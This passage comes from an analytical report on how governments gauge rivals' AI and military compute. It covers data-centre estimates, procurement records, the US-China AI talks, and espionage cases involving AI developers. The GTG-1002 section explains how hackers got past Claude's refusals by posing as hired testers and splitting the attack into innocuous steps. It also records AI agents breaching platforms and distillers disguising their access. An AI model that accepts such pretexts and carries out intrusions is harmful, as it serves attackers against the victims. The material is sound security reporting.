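The research institute Epoch AI keeps an open database of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, researchers find sites through news reports and satellite images, then study commercial imagery, building permits and company statements. They feed the results into models that estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost.

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and a large AI site needs so much cooling that the equipment stands outside, on the roof or around the walls. TechSpot reports that the researchers identify the type of cooling in the images and count the units and, where possible, the fans on each unit. They use a model of cooling equipment to convert the count into the power that the computers inside can draw. Finally, they usually work out the computing capacity from this power and the energy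 efficiency of the most common chips, which differ from company to company, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of Epoch AI's estimates.

One of the sites is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, puts it at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, and projects 351 megawatts and the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts other chips to H100s by dividing their peak speed by the H100's.

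These figures depend on a judgement about which chips the site uses. Epoch AI thinks it uses two Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B and 910C, and its numbers imply about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. As an illustration with invented margins, if the true power were 20% lower and the chips needed 20% more electricity for the same work, the site would hold the equivalent of 54,000 H100s. If the power were 20% higher and the chips needed 20% less electricity, it would hold about 121,000. In the projection for 2028, power doubles but compute rises by only about three-quarters, so a rival who watched only the cooling equipment would overestimate the growth in compute.

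Outside estimates of a data centre are more reliable when its owner discloses details. The company behind two large American sites, Colossus 1 and 2, disclosed its chip types and numbers, which an army is unlikely to do. Estimates differ even for American sites. Epoch AI ranks Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach a gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Outsiders can't easily work out why, partly because SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* observes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't detail how to analyse the images.

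Analysts can also estimate computing power from chip production. Advanced AI chips need specialized fast memory, which Chinese firms struggle to make, so the supply of memory limits how many chips Huawei can produce. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing output in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

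Smuggling is the obvious weakness in an estimate like this, but even a very large error about it would not change the conclusion. Epoch AI calculates that in 2028 Huawei could smuggle in ten times as much memory as it gets domestically and still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Most estimates of a rival's strength would not hold up under so large an error.

A country can use more computing power than its own hardware provides, because it can rent from cloud companies. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, researchers have a reasonably good idea of how much hardware China produces and acquires, but don't know how much computing it rents. If the cloud companies keep track, they don't publish the figure. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote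 access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026. ChinaTalk argues that Washington cannot know how China uses rented computing unless it makes providers identify their customers. None of these estimates separates the army's share from everyone else's, so they give a rough upper limit on what a state could do with AI in a war but do not show how much of that it has tried to do.

### Tenders, patents and papers

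Researchers use procurement records to learn what the Chinese army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), does with AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on such systems. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies and defence research institutes won the most contracts, but most of the suppliers that won more than one were firms that reported no state ownership, many of them young.

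In *Artificial Eyes* (2025), the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future examined the PLA's use of generative AI, which produces text and images. From procurement records, patents and papers, it judged that the PLA had very likely begun adapting language models to intelligence work, including Chinese models such as DeepSeek's and foreign ones such as Meta's, whose weights anyone can download.

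Tenders, contract awards, patents and research papers are better evidence of ambition than of use. A tender describes what a unit wants, an award names a firm that has promised to deliver it, and a patent doesn't require a working product. In November 2024 Reuters described a paper by Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's main research academy, who had built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama model. They claimed it did better than some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's strongest. But they did not explain how they had measured this, or whether any unit used the chatbot, and they had trained it on only 100,000 records of military dialogue. The paper could be evidence of a serious programme or of a student project.

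Classified purchases don't appear in public records, so the sample probably overrepresents less sensitive equipment. It may also be shrinking. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that China had restricted foreign access to databases of procurement documents, patents, company registrations and academic journals, partly because of what American think tanks were learning from them. But an army that advertises its tenders less widely will hear from fewer suppliers.

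The restrictions make trends hard to read. If fewer AI tenders are visible this year, the PLA may have bought less or published less. American analysts made the opposite mistake over Iraq, when they mistook more frequent photographs for more activity.

### Test scores and the disputed gap

Released models seem easiest to measure, because anyone can give them the same test. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The estimate compares when released models from each country reached the same level.

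Well-informed people disagree about how far China trails the United States in AI. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that Chinese models might be only months behind. The same month, eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) described Chinese technology leaders playing down expectations. Justin Lin, who led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, put at less than 20% the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. On chips, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that the Chinese are probably "many years behind".

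Some of this disagreement arises because the speakers are talking about different things. A country can be months behind in released models and years behind in making chips. The speakers also have different interests, since an American laboratory can use a close race to argue for more support, while a Chinese one that wants more chips has reason to stress how far behind it is.

Release dates also don't show how long a developer had a model before releasing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies hold a new model for four months before release and Chinese companies hold theirs for one. If the American model comes out seven months before a comparable Chinese one, the Americans had the ability ten months earlier. The delay matters more for a government, which may use a model long before outsiders can query and score it, or may never release it.

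Public scores might still hint at hidden abilities. Pruet and colleagues observe that improvements in mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks have tended to arrive together, so a group that reaches one threshold first may reach many first. But they also describe "spiky AI", which is extraordinary in a narrow field. A navy's model for finding submarines could be like this, and a rival would then learn very little about it from that country's scores in mathematics.

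Officials sometimes miss evidence that is public. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025, although the company had previewed its reasoning work the previous November. In December it had also published a technical paper on the model R1 was built on, reporting that it had trained that model on 2,048 Nvidia chips and that the final training run cost about $5.6 million. The paper stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people later quoted it as the cost of the whole effort.

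Outsiders can also use public material to check leaked information. In 2026 a transcript emerged of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about his company's computing and Huawei's hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compares several of his claims, which were specific enough to test, with technical papers, company disclosures and supply-chain data.

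### Working out what nobody published

Language models can read tenders and reports of ship sightings far faster than analysts. Pruet and colleagues list as a key uncertainty whether AI will be able to infer protected information from unprotected information. The question applies to social secrets, about what people do and decide, as well as to technological ones.

Weak clues can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a warship will sail tonight, then sees ten small signs, each 1.5 times as likely if the ship is about to sail. If the signs are independent, together they multiply the odds by about 58 and raise the chance to 75%. If five of them merely repeat the other five, the chance is only 29%. An AI that gathers thousands of fragments could combine them very well, or it could count the same rumour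 many times. Something similar to the second problem happened with RYaN, when Moscow treated Soviet officers' reports as confirmation of a fear it had itself passed on to them.

Experiments on ordinary people suggest that the method works for social information. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for personal details such as where the users lived and what they earned. The best model's first guess matched the reference answer about 85% of the time. Those answers were themselves careful guesses by human readers, who could also search the web. The users were also not trying to hide from an intelligence service.

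Armed forces try to hide, but their habits can reveal where they are. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find American forces through patterns in how those forces operate. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that Iranian users had tracked American naval ships with its Claude models. Ships are a natural target for inference because they need ports, fuel and escorts, and people on shore photograph them.

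The report is evidence that people attempt this. How well it works is harder to establish, because checking the answers requires knowing the ships' true positions, which the navy keeps secret. A company can also see only the users of its own service. If someone downloads a model with published weights and runs it on private computers, the developer has no such record.

People can infer technological secrets even without AI, as the rediscovery of GCHQ's cryptography showed. The Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore weapons laboratory in California ran from 1964 to 1967, tested this more closely. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public information, and Livermore's experts judged the design workable. However, the laboratory calculated the results of the tests the physicists proposed, which is help a real outsider would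 lack.

Treutlein and colleagues ran a small test of the same idea on language models in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They trained a model on the distances from a city, identified only by a code number, to other cities. No single training example identified the city, but the model could afterwards identify it as Paris and answer questions about it. Results were unreliable with smaller models and more complicated patterns. The experiment is far from weapons design, but it suggests that removing a secret from a model's training data may not prevent the model from inferring it if scattered hints remain.

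AI could also help by breaking the codes that protect secrets. Pruet and colleagues point out that spies can store encrypted messages now and wait for a way to read them. The quantum threat to encryption came with a long warning. The key algorithm dates from 1994, and the American standards agency announced a competition for replacement codes in 2016. A mathematical discovery by AI might come with much less warning. AI companies have already reported discoveries in this field, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) records the White House's view in December 2026 that they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

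The same progress could hide as much as it exposes, because of the breakthroughs in small data centres that Pruet and colleagues worry about. Nearly every method in this section depends on a project being large or leaving paperwork. Epoch AI can find a site that needs 170 megawatts of cooling, and CSET can find a contract, but a research team that rents a few thousand chips and publishes nothing gives them little to find. A government might therefore become very good at uncovering a rival's older secrets while missing its latest ones, and overestimate how much it knows. In the bargaining example, this overconfidence leads a cautious state to start gambling.

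### What Washington and Beijing tell each other

Governments can also tell each other things directly. In September 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed AI during talks on trade, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) calls this the two countries' first AI dialogue, though the Biden administration had held talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024.

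Later that week, after President Trump hosted President Xi in Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, and promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese government called it AI and said "in" November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises.

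Neither version defines an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold.

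Reporting an accident also reveals a capability. Suppose an American AI agent strays into a Chinese port's network. Washington would want to tell Beijing it was an accident before anyone there took it for the start of an attack. But the warning would also reveal that American agents can get into such networks, and perhaps how. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how it protects sensitive information, which is again the trade-off between transparency and security. Beijing would also have reason to doubt the warning, since a government that had attacked on purpose might send the same one.

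Some incidents become public without any channel for sharing them. VOA mentions that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia reported an OpenAI agent's breach of a government health data portal. Every foreign intelligence service could learn something about American AI from those reports without spying.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release at the US-China AI talks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could help each side interpret the other's published test scores. A week later the talks had not yet taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements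 did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

November's public results came from the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on the 19th. According to Global Times, Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. Trump told reporters the next day that they would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says the trip produced agreements to keep talking more than concrete changes.

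Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It adds that Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons in human hands. Bessent's version covers far more decisions than that agreement, but it is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

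TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and it is hard to see how a rival could. Analysts can use satellite images to count the fans on a roof in Inner Mongolia, but not to tell whether an officer studied a list of targets or approved it unread. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do. He warned that commanders under that pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

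## Reported spying on AI developers and spying carried out with AI

Spies look for information about AI that states and companies want to hide, most of which does not appear in satellite images, tenders or diplomatic statements. Since 2024, American prosecutors, intelligence agencies, companies and journalists have described several cases of spying on AI developers or using AI to break into computers.

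The evidence behind these cases varies in quality. In a trial, the defence can challenge the evidence and the prosecution has to convince a jury. A charge shows only that prosecutors think they can convince a jury. A company or agency that makes an accusation doesn't have to show its evidence to anyone, and a newspaper that quotes unnamed officials depends on what they choose to tell it.

| Case | Kind of evidence, as of early December 2026 | What the spying was probably for |
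|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding at Google | Conviction for theft; the judge threw out the espionage counts, and both sides are appealing | Copying |
| Chinese companies' distillation of American models | Accusations by American companies and three US agencies | Copying |
| Hidden recorder at OpenAI | Criminal charge | Unknown |
| GTG-1002, a hacking campaign that relied on an AI model | Report by Anthropic, whose model the hackers used | Collecting data, for an unknown purpose |
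| Breaches of US agencies with the AI tool Artex | Press report citing US officials | Probably learning government secrets |

None of the five clearly shows a state trying to find out how strong a rival's military AI is.

### The engineer who copied Google's designs

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centres. In May 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading them to his own cloud account. By the following spring he had transferred 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to prosecutors cited in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trade secrets in those documents, listed in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic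 Espionage*, include designs for Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but no model weights.

While still working for Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors also said that an intern used Ding's Google identification card while Ding was in China to make it seem that he was at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

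In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts and let the theft counts stand. Economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires a connection to a foreign state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains. Chhabria saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that he meant to give the secrets to anyone who did. The judge wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023, months after the last upload, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

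Chhabria sentenced Ding in September to one day less than a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding's lawyer had told the jury that his client never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). One of the five, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denied investing in Zhisuan, The Straits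 Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reported.

The court had to decide what Ding intended, but the verdict and sentence don't establish where the designs went, which a government needs to know to estimate the military balance. CSET's study of Chinese contracts found that many of the PLA's repeat AI suppliers are young firms that report no state ownership, so Ding's motive might not have mattered much. A start-up like his, Zhisuan, could have ended up selling to the army anyway.

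What Ding took would also have been worth more to some buyers than to others, because a buyer would have needed the skill and hardware to use it, as Soviet physicists did with Fuchs's reports. Chinese firms are short of advanced memory, so blueprints for Google's chips might have helped them little. The software that links thousands of chips could have been more useful, because a country with weaker chips has to make more of them work together.

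### Copying a model by asking it questions

A developer that distils a rival's model sends it a large number of questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The most useful answers include their reasoning, because the copying model can then learn the steps as well as the conclusion.

Training one model to copy another can take fairly few examples. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also used about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by R1, to train several smaller models that other companies had published. These models gained much of R1's skill at mathematics and coding. DeepSeek was copying its own model, which is an accepted practice.

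American companies object when Chinese companies copy their models. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said their models had been the target of distillation. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. In its own announcement, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to the Chinese company MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

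Two months later the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. The most detailed accusation came on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), from the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency), CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and reports that the campaigns involved billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, across millions of requests. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

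Much of the advisory describes how the companies allegedly disguised their access. American developers block users in China, so the companies allegedly used "transfer stations", grey-market services that forward requests and hide their origin, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among developers. If a provider blocked one route, automated systems switched to another. The agencies add that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

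China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It said that some American firms had disclosed distilling a large number of Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek had answered part of the charge in 2025, when it told reviewers for the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that web pages in its training data contained some text those models had written.

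The ministry's charge of a double standard is only partly convincing. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that allows distillation, but the American companies' terms of use forbid it. People who open thousands of accounts under false names know that the provider would refuse them if they asked openly.

The advisory has its own weaknesses. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The list also includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek may have used the copying for updates it made to its models later in 2025, but then the advisory's dates are wrong. The models that Moonshot AI allegedly copied include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

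The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and not just a supplement. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly ordinary text, so ten billion tokens of copied answers would be less than a thousandth of the total. But developers teach a model to reason and write code in the last stages of training, with much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples. Copied answers could matter a great deal there, as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples suggest. The agencies' claim is therefore plausible for the last stages of training but implausible for training as a whole.

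Whether any of this is espionage depends on what counts as a secret. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models' answers to the public, so each answer is hardly secret, but they try to protect the ability behind the answers. The false identities and hidden routes are typical of spying, though the companies that used them paid for at least some of their subscriptions.

Developers can't distill a military model they can't query, but they can use distillation to improve the commercial models that armed forces adapt. The NSA and other agencies warned that better Chinese models could strengthen China's military and its ability to launch cyberattacks, according to ANI's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*. If Recorded Future is right that the PLA has adapted DeepSeek's models for intelligence work, there is an indirect link between distillation and military use.

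Distillation also makes a country's strength harder to judge from its models' test scores. When Chinese models trail American ones by seven months, an analyst can't tell how far behind they would be without copying. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as companies get better at stopping the practice. Bessent said the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us".

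This is partly true, since a copier can't start until the original is on sale. But a developer can copy to catch up and then improve on the result, as East German factories did least badly in industries that were already close to the West. A government that assumed all its rival's strength came from copying might expect that strength to disappear once American companies closed the accounts. If the rival could do as well without copying, that government would be in the same position as A when it offers 0.2 to a strong B.

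The advisory may also reflect American intelligence gathering on Chinese AI developers. The agencies assert that Moonshot AI used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. An American developer's records can show who asked which questions, but not whether the answers were used for training. The agencies may have inferred that they were from similarities between the two models, read it in something Moonshot published, or learned it from their own spies.

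### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, a team searching an OpenAI conference room for surveillance equipment found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of the television. Nine days later, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked for the company since July 2025.

Associated Press' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI's complaint, cameras recorded Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, though he had no authority to use it. The room had no camera until OpenAI installed one after the discovery, and that camera filmed him going in and looking behind the television. According to the complaint, he had also looked up the company's meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Investigators found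 a similar device in his bag, according to The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*.

The charge against Alfozan is narrower than the publicity suggests. Prosecutors accuse him of trying to intercept conversations, which is a crime whoever the recordings are for. Attorney General Todd Blanche called the alleged conduct an attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications and a serious threat to national security. But the complaint doesn't say why Alfozan wanted the recordings, and we can't tell from his nationality whether he was working for a government. A competitor, an investor or a journalist could also want to know what OpenAI's executives say in private. His lawyer did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office*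 (2026).

OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegation is true, the recorder is the closest that any of the cases at AI developers comes to spying that measures a rival. Executives talk about how good an unreleased model is, when it will be ready and what is going wrong. A listener would learn very little about how to build the model but a good deal about where the company stood. In the models of preventive attack, a rival is assumed to want that information most. The conversations would reveal less about what American forces could do with the model.

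Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known insider warning that AI laboratories are vulnerable to spies. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that the leading American laboratories guarded their most important secrets so poorly that they were practically handing them to the Chinese government. He has said that OpenAI dismissed him partly for sharing a memo about its security with board members. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

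He argued that a spy could get in easily, but he didn't identify one. An employee may notice weak security but would rarely know who had exploited it. The claim that Chinese spies are already in the laboratories is probably true, given what intelligence services do, but nobody outside can check it, and it casts suspicion on the many Chinese researchers who work there. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran a programme against Chinese economic espionage, which it ended partly because of complaints that it treated scientists with Chinese ties unfairly.

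### Hackers who give the work to a model

Hackers had used AI for separate tasks for some time before a company reported that AI had done most of an operation. In the summer of 2025, the security firm Volexity found hackers backed by China using language models to choose targets and write deceptive emails and malicious software. That November, Google reported that hackers linked to the Russian government had attacked Ukraine with malware that, while running, got instructions from an AI model. Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks* describes both cases. North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to make a fake South Korean military identity card, which made their emails more convincing, according to hi-tech.ua's *Chinese hackers carried out the first-ever AI cyber espionage*.

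In November 2025 Anthropic described a larger operation. It said that a group it labelled GTG-1002, which it believed the Chinese government backed, had used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Jacob Klein, who led the company's threat intelligence, said as many as four of the attempted intrusions succeeded. Anthropic said none of the successful intrusions was against the US government, but would not say whether the government had been a target.

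The model was supposed to refuse such work. The hackers got around this by pretending to be security testers hired by the targets and by breaking the attack into small steps that each looked harmless. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the data it found. In one case it searched a victim's internal databases and extracted data by itself.

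Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few decisions, such as whether to go ahead with an attack. According to the hi-tech.ua summary, they spent two to ten minutes checking the model's work after it had prepared an attack. If, for illustration, an operator made six decisions for each target and spent ten minutes on each decision, all 30 targets would have taken about 30 hours of human attention, less than one person's working week. On these figures, trying many targets with AI takes little human time, which matters to a service that wants a broad view of a rival.

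The estimate of 80% to 90% describes how much of the activity was automatic, not how much of the skill the model supplied. Scanning a network involves many small actions, so a person who made only the few important decisions could still have been indispensable. The model also made things up, including passwords, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025). An operator who acts on false results wastes time, and an intelligence service that believed invented documents would have a worse problem. BNO News also repeats an early claim that the system made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic later corrected to thousands in all, often several per second.

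The Chinese embassy called Anthropic's claim that China was responsible for the attack "unfounded speculation". Independent agencies had not confirmed the claim when Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025) described the case. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, praised Anthropic for its openness but asked how it had noticed the attack, how it knew that China was responsible, and which organisations the hackers had attacked.

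Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders search for the same intruder. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence. Anthropic does have an interest in the story, since it sells the model that the hackers used and also recommends it for defence. Its report is still better evidence than most accusations of hacking, because the company could read the instructions the hackers typed, though these are much better evidence of how the attack worked than of who the hackers were.

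Anthropic did not name the victims, so it is impossible to say what the hackers were after. Technology companies may have something worth copying, and government agencies may have information about a state's strength. The report does not connect the operation to military AI.

On 4 December 2026 the New York Times, citing American officials, reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaking into computer systems at several American agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. The hackers used an AI tool called Artex, according to the Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. CISA and the FBI declined to comment to Reuters, and the Chinese embassy said that China opposes hacking and accused others of using the issue to smear it.

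A Chinese engineer had released Artex that summer to help organisations test their own defences, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, which retells the Times report. Artex bombards a target with attempts to exploit known flaws that the owner has not yet fixed. This crude approach works best against neglected systems. Days before the report, CISA had warned that attackers were using Artex and similar tools more often, and that the tools made intrusions faster and larger in scale.

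Nobody has said publicly how far the hackers got, what they took, or whether they targeted those agencies deliberately. It is unclear whether this was a planned operation or the kind of opportunistic probing that Chinese hackers have done before, but officials and specialists found it unusual that so many intrusions happened at once. If the hackers reached CIA or FBI files, the most likely gain was knowledge of what Washington knows about China and who is spying for the United States. If the Chinese government learned this, it could close the leaks, which would make American estimates of Chinese strength less accurate.

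President Trump played the breaches down. "We spy on China, they spy on us," he said, adding that he thought the Americans did it better. Six weeks earlier his State Department had imposed sanctions over files copied from Google. The two reactions suggest some tolerance for reading a government's secrets and very little for copying a company's technology. The evidence for that tolerance is only one president's remark, though, and he might feel differently about an intrusion into a network that controls weapons. AI Frontiers doubted that rivals would give each other the leeway to spy on AI that the superpowers allowed during the Cold War.

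### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Four of the five cases concern companies wholly or in part, and the clearest of these involve copying. Copying is much easier to notice than efforts to measure a rival's military AI, so these cases do not show that spies care little about measuring it. Ding uploaded more than a thousand documents, and the alleged distillers sent millions of questions, while a spy who wants to know whether a rival's drone swarm works may need only one test report or one conversation.

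Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state runs 100 spying operations, half to copy a rival's technology and half to measure its strength. If the rival detects 20% of the copying operations and 2% of the measuring operations, it will find ten cases of copying and one of measuring. Anyone who counted the published cases would think spies spent more than 90% of their effort on copying.

Victims also choose what to disclose. In July 2024 the New York Times revealed that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of its technology. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. It may have been right, but the public learned of the theft more than a year later, and only because somebody talked to a reporter.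 Companies have reason to keep quiet when they are preparing to raise money and to speak up when they want the government to act against their competitors, as American AI developers do in the case of distillation.

Governments have their own reasons for choosing when to make an accusation of spying public. An agency that finds an intruder may prefer to keep quiet and watch what the intruder looks for. The joint advisory appeared a little over two weeks before Trump received Xi in Washington. That timing doesn't make the advisory false, but the date of an accusation is a poor guide to when the spying happened, and a year with many accusations didn't necessarily have more spying.

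Nearly all the public evidence also comes from the United States. American courts publish their documents, American companies run the models that hackers elsewhere use, and American newspapers print leaks from officials. China's Ministry of State Security has accused the NSA of hacking, including a break-in at the centre that keeps China's official time. There is no well-known public case of American spies inside a Chinese AI company, though Trump's remark makes it likely that some have tried.

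Who can detect AI-assisted hackers depends on where they run the AI. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 because every instruction passed through its service. When hackers run a published model or a tool like Artex on their own machines, only the victim has a chance of catching them. Reports from AI companies will therefore tend to describe hackers who were careless enough to use an American service, and could capture a smaller share of AI-assisted spying even as the total rises.

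Historians learned how many informants the Stasi had only because East Germany collapsed and its files survived. Spying to assess a rival's military AI may stay hidden even longer, because a government that can observe a rival's tests well will say nothing that might lead the rival to hide them.

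## Tests of AI as an intruder

Reported cases of AI-assisted spying are a poor guide to what AI can do, because careful intruders don't get caught. Testers avoid this problem by having an AI model attack a network of their own and counting how often it takes control. They know exactly what instructions the model had and how far it got. But they also choose the network, and in the published tests the networks imitate those of companies rather than armies.

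Most of the public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that tests the most capable models, often before their release.

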